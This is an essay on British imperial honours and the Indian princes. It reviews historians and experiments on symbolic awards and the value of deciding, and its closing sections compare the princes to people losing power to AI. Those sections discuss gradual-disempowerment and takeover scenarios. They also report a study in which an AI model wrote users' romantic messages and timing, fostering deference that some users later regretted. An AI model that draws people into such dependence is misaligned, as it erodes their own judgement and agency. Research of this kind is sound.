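Codell describes differences between the three assemblies that a single theory of "the durbar" tends to hide. Lytton chose a medieval theme in 1877. He refused Indian decoration, had trumpeters in medieval costume play a fanfare from Wagner's *Tannhäuser*, and had a Bengal civil servant, Robert Taylor, invent about eighty coats of arms for the princes. His ceremonies faced the Ridge, where the British had fought the rebels in 1857.

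Curzon's theme in 1903 was modernity, and his ceremonies faced away from the Ridge. His pavilion copied one of Emperor Akbar's buildings at Agra. The 1911 ceremonies had no central theme, but George V and Queen Mary sat in full regalia on a balcony of the Red Fort, as Mughal emperors had, while people filed past below. After the couple left their thrones at the durbar itself, many Indians ran from the stands to kiss the thrones and the ground in front of them.

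Codell thinks the intended audience of the ceremonies changed. In 1877 and 1903 the organisers hoped to secure the loyalty of the princes and Indian professionals, but by 1911 they wanted the loyalty of the Indian public. If she is right, the princes' role changed too. Lytton had courted them because he thought the peasants would follow their chiefs. By 1911 the British were appealing to the public directly, and the princes were there partly as a spectacle.

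### Cannadine's *Ornamentalism*

David Cannadine, a historian of the British aristocracy, extended the argument from India to the whole empire. The title of his book *Ornamentalism* (2001) plays on *Orientalism* (1978), in which the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Europeans had imagined the East as their own opposite, irrational and unable to progress. Said's followers made race and difference the main themes of imperial history. Cannadine replied that the people who ran the empire spent at least as much effort looking for similarities as for differences.

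According to a favourable account of *Ornamentalism* in *The New York Review of Books*, Cannadine had already argued in *Class in Britain* (1998) that the British described their own society as a finely graded ladder, as three classes, or as "them and us", and that the ladder had been the most persuasive description in every period. In *Ornamentalism* he argues that officials applied it abroad between about 1850 and 1950. They saw similar ladders in India, Malaya, Fiji and West Africa, and treated the people at the top as rough equivalents of the gentry at home.

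They then joined the ladders together, with the British monarch at the top. Orders of knighthood, durbars, royal tours and government houses made the arrangement visible. Cannadine calls this ornamentalism, which he defines as "hierarchy made visible, immanent and actual" (quoted in Marshall 2001).

Much of the general argument rests on two stories. At a London party in 1881, the hosts gave King Kalakaua of Hawaii precedence over the crown prince of Germany. When the German objected, the future Edward VII told him that a king outranked a prince. In Fiji, Lady Gordon, the governor's wife, found the leading Fijians perfectly well bred, but her children's nurse looked down on them as an inferior race. Lady Gordon wrote that she did not like to tell the nurse that "these ladies are my equals, which she is not!"

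India is Cannadine's richest case. Before 1857 British reformers saw the princes as feudal leftovers, but afterwards officials cultivated them as allies. Cannadine reads Lytton's Assemblage as a tribute to an ancient social order headed by the princes. The British created many new honours in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many of them for India. The book's frontispiece shows Curzon and the Maharaja of Gwalior, each with a foot on a tiger he has shot.

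Private letters also suggest that British officials liked the princes. Lord George Hamilton, the secretary of state, told Curzon in November 1900 that the Rajput princes were "such gentlemen" and very pleasant to deal with. He was writing to a colleague and had no need to flatter the princes, so his letter is better evidence that he liked them than any durbar speech.

In a passage quoted by Malik (2014), in *From the Archives*, Cannadine also writes that the officials' attachment to "traditional" India encouraged them to disregard another India that was "urban, educated, modernising middle class, nationalist". Lytton, for example, had contempt for Indians who wrote for the newspapers.

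In a chapter called "Limitations", he admits that his picture is "partial (and partisan)" and that there was always a large gap between what the system's makers intended and what resulted. Caste, the closest Indian equivalent to the British social hierarchy, seemed to put the wrong people on top. He also accepts that imperial rule brought change whether or not officials wanted it.

If Cannadine is right, "compensation" is a poor word for the honours, because it implies making up for a loss, whereas the officials he describes were recognising men they saw as fellow aristocrats. But the British did not offer this recognition on equal terms, as the viceroy's 31-gun salute and Curzon's campaign against royal crowns on princes' writing paper showed. Officials might think of a maharaja as a kind of duke, but many maharajas thought of themselves as kings, and the British system of ranks did not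 allow for another king in India.

### Did the British admire the princes or need them?

Cannadine's sharpest critic on motive was Schwarz (2001), in *A Bit of Bunting*, who accuses him of treating expediency as a principle. Schwarz's best argument is that if a love of hierarchy at home had shaped policy in India, the British should have been kindest to Indian aristocrats early in the nineteenth century, when Britain was most aristocratic. British society became less hierarchical as Parliament widened the vote in 1832 and 1867, but policy in India moved in the opposite direction. Before 1857 governors-general dispossessed landlords, annexed states and built up a Western-educated middle class. The British began to favour the princes only after the revolt that year had frightened them.

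He also quotes the supposed romantics. Disraeli thought that "Orientals" attached "enormous value to very slight distinctions". Lytton wrote that the further east one went, the more important "a bit of bunting" became. Sir John Strachey, a trusted adviser to two viceroys, despised the princes so much that he never accepted even the practical case for cultivating them. Schwarz adds that almost every empire has worked through local rulers because it is cheap. In Uganda in the 1890s, twenty-five British officials claimed authority over three million people, and they could see that they needed the local aristocracy's support without any theory of rank.

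Canning's choice of princes for the first Stars of India supports Schwarz, because it rewarded service during the revolt. So does London's refusal in 1876 to let Lytton create an Indian peerage and council. Ministers who really admired an Indian aristocracy might have allowed them.

Other evidence is harder for him to explain. When Lytton wrote about bunting, he was trying to persuade a practical minister, so he had reason to make a practical case. More important, the British ranked themselves in the same way, though not to secure anyone's loyalty. According to The New York Review of Books, their "warrant of precedence" in India had seventy-seven ranks and decided who sat where at dinner, so the viceroy's wife spent whole seasons in Calcutta beside the same few dignitaries. Expediency explains why the British turned to the princes after 1857, but not why they took such trouble over details,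 such as the months Prince Albert spent choosing a name for the Star.

Marshall asks how many people held the views that Cannadine describes. He was well placed to ask, since Cannadine had drawn on his earlier work about the British carrying their social models abroad. He accepts that most officials came from genteel, more or less rural families and were conservative by instinct. Their preference for old social structures, he says, shaped some policies, such as a Punjab law of 1900 that protected villagers from a free market in land. But he points out that even late in the nineteenth century the British in India were more inclined to intervene for the peasant than for the landlord. He suggests that many who served the empire simply "went along" with it and may have thought the ceremonies mumbo-jumbo.

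Marshall's doubts limit the claim without overturning it, because the opinions of the viceroy and the Political Department mattered more to the princes than those of the average engineer or soldier in India. According to the journal that published Marshall's review, Cannadine was pleased to accept it and would not respond further. His fullest answer to his critics was already in the book, in the chapter on limitations.

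### Race, violence and money

Other reviewers thought that Cannadine had left out the most important things. A journal devoted much of a 2002 issue to the book, with Peter Hansen among the contributors. Crais (2003), in *Past the Pax*, faulted both its method and its account of earlier scholarship. The historian Antoinette Burton, in a review carried by History Cooperative, called Cannadine's version of Said a straw man. She argued that people who put class above race risk overlooking the continuing effects of race in Britain itself, and that the book suits readers who prefer an account of empire without racial violence and struggle.

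MacKenzie (2001), in *Prejudice behind the pomp and baubles*, criticises Cannadine for relying on aristocrats, senior administrators and conservative writers. Businessmen, teachers, missionaries and junior officers hardly appear in his sources, and MacKenzie thinks race shaped their world far more than rank did. He doubts that a Zulu king would ever have gone in to dinner ahead of a German prince. In his view, the empire had a visible hierarchy of honours and a less visible one of race and wealth, and the second mattered more. When Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, handed over India, he quickly dropped the princes, which infuriated Sir Conrad Corfield, the official responsible for them.

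Lady Gordon's story supports both sides, because she treats Fijian ladies as equals but the nurse, who also belonged to the empire, does not. The story about Kalakaua is worse for Cannadine's argument than it first seems. In the full version, the future Edward VII says that Kalakaua is either a king or a common man of his race, for whom he uses a slur, and that such a man would not have been at the party. Kalakaua's rank exempted him from a prejudice that still applied to other Hawaiians.

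Malik, who broadly agrees with Cannadine, gives an equally awkward example. After Governor Eyre savagely put down a rebellion in Jamaica in 1865, his defenders argued that black Jamaicans were no different from English costermongers and cab drivers. Malik is right that this was class prejudice as much as colour prejudice, but the people Eyre had attacked were Jamaican peasants, not English workers.

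Even Indian princes were not wholly exempt from racial prejudice. Officials worried about a prince's relations with white women in Europe, however high his gun salute. According to Pillai, a veteran of British India described the typical prince in print in 1881 as "monstrous and bloated in bulk" and dressed up like a dancing girl.

Pillai's example is Ravi Varma's 1887 portrait of Asvathi Tirunal, a sixteen-year-old prince of Travancore, in English trousers on a tricycle. He later became the first graduate among the princes. A critic at Simla disliked his "modern and progressive air" and would have preferred flowing white robes and a jewel or two. If the British had mainly wanted the princes to resemble them, the trousers should have pleased them. Pillai concludes that a prince could become almost modern in British eyes but never fully so.

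Critics also fault Cannadine's book for neglecting the empire's economic affairs. Schwarz is astonished that a study of how the British saw their empire never mentions their worries about the national economy. Marshall points out that famine and disease killed millions in the Indian countryside in the 1890s, when officials were supposedly contemplating a glittering and traditional India. The British gave the Nizam titles for Berar but kept control of the cotton-growing province, which supports the economic objection.

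MacKenzie also notes that several of the empire's most influential men did without honours. Cecil Rhodes never received one. Joseph Chamberlain, the most powerful of colonial secretaries, stayed outside the system, and Rudyard Kipling refused a knighthood and twice turned down the Order of Merit. Churchill declined a dukedom in 1945. MacKenzie suggests that men of real importance felt above such things. There are too many exceptions for this to be a rule. Curzon, for example, had as much power as anyone in India and wore every star he was entitled to. But a man with power or fame of his own lost little by refusing a title, while a prince who refused one risked damaging his relations with the government that had recognised his heir.

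### Princes who used the ceremonies

All these writers focus mainly on the British. Barbara Ramusack's survey *The Indian Princes and their States* (2004) returned attention to the rulers. According to Sahota, its main proposition is that the princes were not "a mere pageant", the phrase that Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, had used of the Mughal emperor. Ramusack shows them constantly trying to balance their own power with British supremacy, and customary law with bureaucratic procedure. Sahota complains that her book is more a collection of topics than an argument.

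He himself draws a bolder conclusion from it, suggesting that rulers whom the British had shut out of politics put their political energy into religion, art and display, and later brought what they had made there back into politics. His example is the plain white dress that Sayajirao of Baroda wore to the 1911 durbar.

Aya Ikegame's *Princely India Re-imagined* (2012) finds something similar in Mysore, where the British took over the administration in 1831 and kept it for fifty years. Ikegame argues that in those years royal ritual and the king's social duties multiplied, and that the palace rebuilt its ties with local society. Dirks would have expected the crown to be hollow in this period. No other study comes as close to describing ceremony as a substitute for power from the ruler's side. But the king performed this ceremony for his own people, and the British did not award it to him.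 It also preserved a following that his family still had when it recovered the state in 1881.

Pillai goes furthest in objecting to the view of ritual as a consolation prize, partly because the princes were so good at turning it against the British. His best story is about the Nizam of Hyderabad, who at first refused the Star of India and then put off the investiture for as long as he could. At the ceremony he would not let anyone hang the insignia round his neck, saying it was like a slave's collar. He took it from the British representative's hand, put it on his throne and sat on it.

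Other rulers used ceremony to control what their subjects knew. After one Resident gave a nawab unwelcome news, he was astonished to see the nawab hand out robes of honour and order public rejoicing, so that it looked as though the British had granted everything the nawab wanted. In Hyderabad, Residents wanted to keep their shoes on in the Nizam's presence. The court resisted for two generations and gave way when the Nizam was three years old. Holkar of Indore compared British India to a well-built house in 1877, though officials called his disloyalty "notorious". Pillai thinks Holkar would flatter the British as long as they left Indore alone.

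These stories are good evidence that the princes understood the ceremonies and did not passively accept their meaning, but they are weaker evidence about power. The Nizam still became a knight of the Star of India, and Pillai mentions nothing that he gained by sitting on the badge. Sayajirao's experience after 1911 shows that defiance could be dangerous. Small acts of it seem to have been safest where the Resident was the main witness and could decide how seriously to take them.

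Pillai has stronger evidence that the princes had political ambitions that had little to do with ceremony. Rulers gave money to the early Congress, and in 1887 the government told Mysore to stop. Ganga Singh of Bikaner, who signed the Treaty of Versailles, wanted Britain to declare that self-government within the empire was its aim in India. He also hoped that the princes would work with British India's democratic politicians. Officials told him that if the states disliked interference in their affairs, they should not interfere in British India's. In 1917 one official warned against letting the princes form "a sort of trade union", because together they would be formidable.

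The princes never bargained very effectively as a group, partly because they insisted on their superiority to one another. In the Chamber of Princes, according to Pillai, Rajput rulers sneered at Marathas and the Nizam was appalled at the thought of sitting as an equal with minor princes. The houses of Udaipur and Jodhpur had cared about precedence for centuries, but British officials had spent sixty years giving the princes finer and finer distinctions to quarrel over. Neither Cannadine nor Pillai makes much of how these distinctions divided the princes, although the division may have harmed them more than any humiliation at a durbar.

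### Loyalty as an exchange

Recent work has moved further from the durbars themselves. Segura-Garcia (2024) follows Sayajirao to America and treats him as an anticolonial politician. *Rajabhakti* (Satpathy 2024) examines the language of loyalty to the monarch in Odisha, in eastern India. Satpathy writes mainly about townspeople and seldom about princes, but his subjects were also deciding how to respond to a distant queen, and he shows that loyal language could serve several purposes.

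Some people used it to separate the Queen from her officials. When the proclamation of 1858 seemed to discourage Christian missions, John Buckley, a Baptist missionary at Cuttack, decided that the gracious parts were Victoria's own and that officials had added the rest. Educated residents of the town later adopted the same distinction, which let them criticise the government while remaining loyal. Princes did much the same when they appealed over a viceroy's head, as Takht Singh did after the Ajmer durbar.

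Satpathy finds a second kind of loyalty in Gaurishankar Ray, a newspaper editor who also worked for the local administration. He argues that Ray's loyalty resembled a market in which each side pursued its own interest, although the British had much more to bargain with. This idea suits the princes better than "compensation", which implies a settled claim, because they could accept what the British offered and later ask for more, as the Nizams did over Berar.

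Satpathy's main example is a town hall that never opened. After the Assemblage of 1877, the leading residents of Cuttack resolved to build one in honour of the new Empress, at a cost of 47,000 rupees. The fundraising committee included Ray and the rulers of Mayurbhanj and Keonjhar, whom the British had made maharajas at the time of the Assemblage. Some people wrote to Ray's newspaper that scholarships for poor students or an industrial school would do more good, and he replied that no further debate was needed. Subscriptions came in slowly, and the committee could not raise enough even after cutting the estimate to 30,000 rupees and then to 20,000. In 1886 the subscribers agreed to give what they had to a fund for women's medical care, and the Queen approved.

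## Experiments on honours, status and the wish to decide

When a prince praised his knighthood, he was usually addressing the government that had given it to him and could also depose him. Volunteers in an experiment have much less reason to flatter anyone. Researchers can also give an honour or the right to decide to some volunteers and not others, then compare the groups. Since about 2011, economists and psychologists have used such experiments to study how people respond to purely symbolic awards, how much they will pay to make their own decisions, and why they want power. The participants were mostly students and internet users, so the results bear on the princes only indirectly.

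### An award for new Wikipedia editors

A larger gun salute could bring a prince a bigger escort, a grander form of address and a sign of the viceroy's favour, so it is hard to tell how much he valued the honour itself. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested an honour that brought almost no other benefits. Many new volunteer editors were leaving Wikipedia. Gallus and a group of experienced editors created an award, the "Edelweiss with Star", for newcomers to the German-language edition.

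Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had barely contributed. This left about 370 newcomers, and she picked 150 of them at random. The winners received a message and a small picture on their discussion pages, and their pseudonyms appeared on an official list. They received no money, and since most editors were anonymous, the award could hardly help their careers. The announcement did not mention that the winners had been chosen at random.

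Gallus compared 1,617 winners with 2,390 similar newcomers who had not won. In the month after the award, 42 per cent of the winners were active, against 35 per cent of the others. For work on articles alone, the figures were 36 and 32 per cent. The gap in general activity shrank from five percentage points in the first quarter to three in the fourth, and by the fifth it was no longer statistically significant.

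Lytton was right that "a bit of bunting" can influence people, but the effect was modest. Although a single edit on Wikipedia was enough to count as active, more than half of the winners made none in the following month. Gallus is cautious about a surprising result from one experiment. She calculates that someone who had given the idea a 1 per cent chance of being true should now give it about 17 per cent, and someone who had started at 20 per cent should now give it 83 per cent.

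The experiment also left out rivalry, which caused much of the trouble in princely India. The newcomers who missed the award probably did not know it existed. Gallus did not assign the higher levels at random, because earlier winners who had worked for a second honour might have been discouraged if they missed it. The Government of India could not hide its awards from the princes who missed them. Jodhpur could find out, for example, that Jaipur had been given two more guns in its salute in 1869.

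A more basic limitation is that the winners had not lost anything, since they could edit Wikipedia as freely before the award as after it. The experiment therefore shows that an honour can encourage people, but not that it can console them for a loss.

### Putting a price on a decision

People may insist on making a decision only because they expect a better result. To find out whether they also value deciding itself, a researcher has to separate this from the value of the result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised a two-part experiment to do this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

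In the first part, one player, the principal, controls a risky project and can hand it over to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it and decides how much effort to put in. An effort of 50 gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and more effort costs more. Both players write down in advance what they would do. The principal also names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up control. She does not know what the agent has written, so her best strategy is to name the level at which she would be equally happy to keep control or hand it over.

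Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated the experiment in France and Japan for *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020), which includes a worked example. Suppose the principal would put in an effort of 50 herself and would hand over control if the agent put in at least 40. Once the points she spends on effort are deducted, keeping control gives her an even chance of 195 points or 75. Handing it over to an agent who puts in 40 gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. By naming 40 as her minimum, she shows that she finds the two options equally attractive.

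In the second part, she sees the same two gambles as ordinary lotteries, mixed in with others, and nobody tells her where they came from. For each one she states the smallest certain sum she would accept instead. Suppose she says 140 points for the gamble that came from keeping control and 160 for the one that came from handing it over. She now values the second gamble more, although she treated the two situations as equal when one of them included the right to decide. That right must have been worth the difference to her:

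**Value of deciding = 160 − 140 = 20 points**

A subject's attitude to risk and her feelings about the other player's earnings affect both parts of the experiment, so the comparison allows for them. In a 2013 version of their paper, Bartling and colleagues report that subjects valued the lotteries that resulted from handing over control 16.7 per cent more, on average, than those that resulted from keeping it. Most subjects put a positive value on deciding, and this value rose with the amount at stake.

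Ferreira and colleagues' replication gave a similar result. They analysed 274 principals, all students, and found average differences of 13 to 25 per cent, depending on the country and the version of the experiment. Across the ten games, an average of 89 per cent of the principals placed a positive value on deciding.

The main weakness is the difficulty of the task. The method depends on people accurately judging, several times, the point at which they would give up control, and Ferreira and colleagues admit that the setting is abstract and demanding. The sums were also small. At the exchange rate of €2.50 for 100 points, French students valued being in control at about 91 cents when the other player was a computer.

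### People who would rather not choose

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, use a simpler method. They ask a person to make ten choices between lotteries and use these choices to identify two lotteries the person likes equally. They then measure how much the person would pay to pick one of the two instead of letting someone else pick. Because the person likes both equally, choosing between them cannot get that person a better result.

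Among 1,422 people recruited online, 53.8 per cent would pay to make the choice themselves, giving up 14 per cent of the lottery's expected value on average. Another 27.1 per cent would pay to have someone else choose, giving up 9 per cent on average, and the remaining 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way. The method works only if the two lotteries are equally attractive, and about half of the subjects made less than highly consistent choices. But the average value of choosing was similar among the most consistent subjects (5.6 per cent) and in the whole sample (5.0 per cent).

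Because a minority of participants disliked choosing, we can't assume that every prince resented his loss of power. Keen found that authority in many states passed from the ruler to his chief minister, and some rulers may have been glad to be rid of the work. If such a ruler said he was happy with his salute and his Star of India, he may have meant it. But choosing between two lotteries takes a few seconds, so how someone feels about it is weak evidence of whether they would enjoy governing a state.

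How much people value deciding may also depend on who or what would decide instead. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average amount people would pay to choose fell by half. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite among Japanese students, who valued control at about 41 points when the alternative was a computer and 19 when it was a person. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results conflict.

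Surveys outside the laboratory suggest that the wish to choose is common but varies in strength. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) found this wish in general-population samples from nine countries, with stark differences between countries. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare, as onlookers, sets of options for others, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. However, onlookers give up nothing when they judge how much freedom other people should have.

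### Power over others and freedom from them

The principals in Bartling and colleagues' experiment were also deciding what another person would earn, so they may have enjoyed power over that person. Bartling and colleagues cite Adam Smith's argument from the 1760s that slave owners in a democracy would never free their slaves because they loved domination too much.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this by changing the agent. In one version the agent was a person, in another it was a computer, and in a third a computer made the decisions but a person received the agent's earnings. If the principals enjoyed power over others, they should have valued control more when it affected a person's earnings than when they faced only a computer. In France the difference was not statistically significant, and in Japan there were weak signs that they valued control less when a person's earnings were at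 stake. The students valued carrying out their own decision rather than having power over others.

*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies in Europe, the United States and India that distinguished power as influence over other people from power as autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence. People who experienced power as autonomy, but not those who experienced it as influence, had a stronger desire for it. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also reduced the desire for more power.

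These studies concern how people experience power, which may differ from how much power they have. Influence and autonomy are hard to separate outside an experiment, because a job with authority over others usually brings more freedom too. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017) later tried to clarify how the two are related in *Does influence beget autonomy?*.

However, *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (2023), an earlier version of Freundt, Herz and Kopp's paper, cites a laboratory experiment by Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman in which people paid to determine what others received. Some people evidently do want power over others for its own sake, so Smith was not entirely wrong.

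The larger princes had much influence over their own subjects but lacked freedom from the Resident and the viceroy. If Lammers and colleagues are right, the princes should have minded British interference more than any limit on their authority over other people. Complaints such as the twenty-three points of 1919 are consistent with this. Unlike extra guns in a prince's salute, Minto's policy of non-interference kept the Resident away.

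Another set of experiments suggests that the princes may have drawn their satisfaction from the power they still had. Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011), in *Power and Choice*, argue that power over others and choice over one's own affairs both satisfy a need for personal control, so that having one makes people want the other less. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* reports that people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people with plenty of choice strove less for power. A Nizam who had lost control of his foreign policy could still do much as he liked in Hyderabad. If he seemed content, his freedom at home may have been a bigger reason than his 21-gun salute. The comparison is limited because an experiment can make people feel powerful or powerless only for a short time, while a Nizam lived with both power and powerlessness all his life.

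### Respect that nobody can order

In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research on whether people want status for its own sake. According to PsyPost (2015), they judged hundreds of studies by a common set of criteria. They concluded that this desire is fundamental, does not simply come from a need to belong, and appears across cultures, ages and personalities. People's self-esteem, well-being and health seem to depend on how much status others give them.

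This supports taking the quarrels over seats and salutes seriously. The review also discusses anger and stress in people whose status is under threat, and Takht Singh's departure from the Ajmer durbar would make a good example. It is less useful for the present question because respected people often also have more money and freedom, so a link between status and well-being does not show what status would do for someone who had lost them.

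The review defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and distinguishes it from power. A gun salute was not status by that definition, because the gunners fired when officials told them to. It could bring a prince status only if other people thought more of him for it. The Maharana of Udaipur who considered the GCIE fit for lowly bureaucrats did not think it would. Fateh Singh's standing among other Rajputs in 1903 was much closer to status in this sense, and the British had not given it to him.

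### Separate wants, and whether people would trade them

On this evidence, status and control look more like separate wants than two ways of satisfying the same one. Autonomy reduced people's desire for power in Lammers and colleagues' studies, and choice did so in Inesi and colleagues' work. Neither result implies that a title would have the same effect.

People can want two things separately and still trade one for the other. Ferreira and colleagues define the value of deciding as the sum a principal demands "as a compensation" for giving it up, and most of their students would have accepted a modest sum. Nothing in these experiments suggests that control is beyond price, but they only offered money for it, not honours. Walter's 1876 memorandum, which ranked gun salutes above tribute relief, also compared honours with money and did not consider control.

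In a direct test, researchers would take a decision away from a group, give half its members a public honour in return, and see whether those members would pay less to get the decision back. None of the experiments described here did this.

Even that test would involve small stakes. Ferreira and colleagues' sessions lasted about two and a half hours, and the French students earned roughly €35. The principals could also set the terms on which they gave up control, which no prince could do with the Company's army in his territory. Since the value of deciding rose with the stakes in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, a ruler would presumably have wanted far more than a student did to give up control. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a Hamburg thesis, also found that the value depends on the stakes, on risk and on whether people face gains or losses, so a percentage measured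 in a lottery experiment can't safely be applied to a kingdom.

A session of a few hours also cannot show whether someone who loses power for good gets used to it after some years or resents it more as the consequences become clear. The grandfathers of most of the princes at Lytton's Assemblage had signed away their states' armies and foreign relations, so the princes may have missed these powers less than someone who had once used them. But Bahadur Shah, who had inherited little except a title and some claims, still refused to sell the claims.

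## Could ceremonial standing satisfy people who had lost power to AI?

The princes lost their armies and diplomacy to another government, which had defeated some of them and could defeat the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without a war. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at one job after another, and companies, governments and individuals hand over the work for ordinary reasons. Ministers still sign laws and shareholders still own companies, but their wishes have less and less effect on what happens.

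Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how people could lose power to AI in the economy, culture and the state. AI systems replace workers, then the people who make economic decisions. They produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and may exploit people's weaknesses. Governments hand their work to AI and become efficient but undemocratic. These losses reinforce one another. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to look after them, which it loses once machines do the work.

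Formal authority can survive all this. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians might "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI systems advise them, draft their laws and carry them out. One of them, replying to a sceptical online post called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings, who had considerable control over the duties and could spend the money. The tax authority still carries the King's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how the money is spent.

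*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. It adds that people could remain alive and prosperous throughout. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back.

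Kulveit and colleagues also consider a worse outcome, in which they liken people to cattle on an industrial farm. A title would be of little use there. Ceremonial standing could matter only in the milder outcome, where people stay comfortable and keep their offices. None of these writers discusses the Indian princes, so any lesson from princely India is an inference.

### Would everyone really lose power?

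*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do all the work, people stop earning wages, but the owners of companies and other assets still collect income. AI systems could invest that income for them, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. The post asks why these leaders would keep competing until they lost control.

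The answer depends heavily on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. If alignment succeeds, power will probably end up with a few people, according to the post. It gives a rough guess that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The co-author who brought up the tax authority replied that the head of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. An AI system that faithfully served the institution might therefore not serve the person in charge. Property is not completely safe either, because owners depend on a state to enforce their rights.

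This disagreement matters for ceremonial standing because it affects who would hand out the honours. If a small group of people kept control of the AI systems, everyone else, like the princes, would be dealing with a human government that might want their goodwill. If no human kept control, it is much less clear who would give the honours, or why.

The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they could. Leaving big decisions to humans might come to look like leaving them to a ten-year-old. British officials who governed a state on behalf of a boy ruler could have made a similar argument, and they sometimes did leave a more efficient administration. But the boy normally got his state back when he grew up, whereas people who handed their decisions to a more capable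 AI would have no set date for getting them back.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios portray the public as too passive. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss of power and none that slows it down. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Psychologists also describe "reactance", an urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened.

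He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or autonomy. The outcome would depend on each country's laws and political system. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of superhuman AI change politics enough to redirect the technology. If many people believe a prediction of disempowerment, their political response could help prevent it.

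Jedlička makes a good case that the process would not be smooth, but his examples do not show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. The Indian revolt of 1857 frightened the British into no longer annexing princely states, but it also led them to depose the Mughal emperor.

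Jedlička mentions redistribution and "protected roles" as measures that might prevent a conflict. Honours could be part of such a settlement, since a government that feared a backlash would have a reason to flatter people that a secure government would lack. The Crown founded the Star of India in similar circumstances, within four years of the revolt.

### Did kings lose power peacefully?

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, uses monarchs to make the idea less strange. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, he asks how kings with absolute power became figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre". He also mentions the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

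A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* thought the kings were a bad example because they had lost power through "a lot of bloodshed and threat of bloodshed". Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II defied it again and lost his throne. Louis XVI of France was also beheaded. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused. The reader thought the proper parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force, after which others surrendered without a fight.

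The same reader accepted that ideas had also played a part. The French court read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. But AI could supply clever writers to every side, so people who wanted to keep power would not have to read their opponents for entertainment. This assumes that readers would choose the arguments that suited their interests, which they do not reliably do now.

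Another commenter offered a less violent explanation. Medieval lords had supported a king partly because they needed someone to settle their disputes, and he could do little without them. Once kings gained real power of their own, the lords no longer had this reason to support one.

The threat of force lay behind many peaceful concessions. In India, the East India Company's army backed its treaties with the princes. If people stopped resisting AI because they expected to lose, their silence would not mean they had consented.

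Duvenaud's comparison still works for the end of the process, since Britain's modern monarchs have high standing and little power. But they are not much help in judging how losing power feels because, like most of the princes of 1877, they never held the powers their ancestors had lost. If AI displaced people within a few years, those who received honours would remember making the decisions themselves.

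### Approving what AI has written

There are many positions between making a decision and merely lending one's name to it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, provides some evidence of how far people can move along that range while keeping the formal right to refuse. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Duvenaud was another of the four.

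The team used privacy-preserving software to rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or leading them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

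Some of the rare cases come close to ceremonial approval. Users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The users seem to have sent the messages with little or no change, then come back for the next one. Every message went out in the user's name, and the user could have rewritten any of them. Some users later regretted messages Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

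At the time, though, people seemed to like these conversations. Among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a bad guide to people's interests, or that people may have "a robust human desire to defer". The second explanation fits the decision-rights experiments, in which a sizeable minority would pay to have someone else choose.

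The approval was followed by regret, which suggests that contentment should not be judged too early. A prince leaving Lytton's tent with a new medal might also have said he was pleased with the occasion, whatever he thought of it a month later.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the ratings between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, because the people giving feedback may have changed over that period. They could see single conversations but not what most users did next, so they mainly measured the potential for harm.

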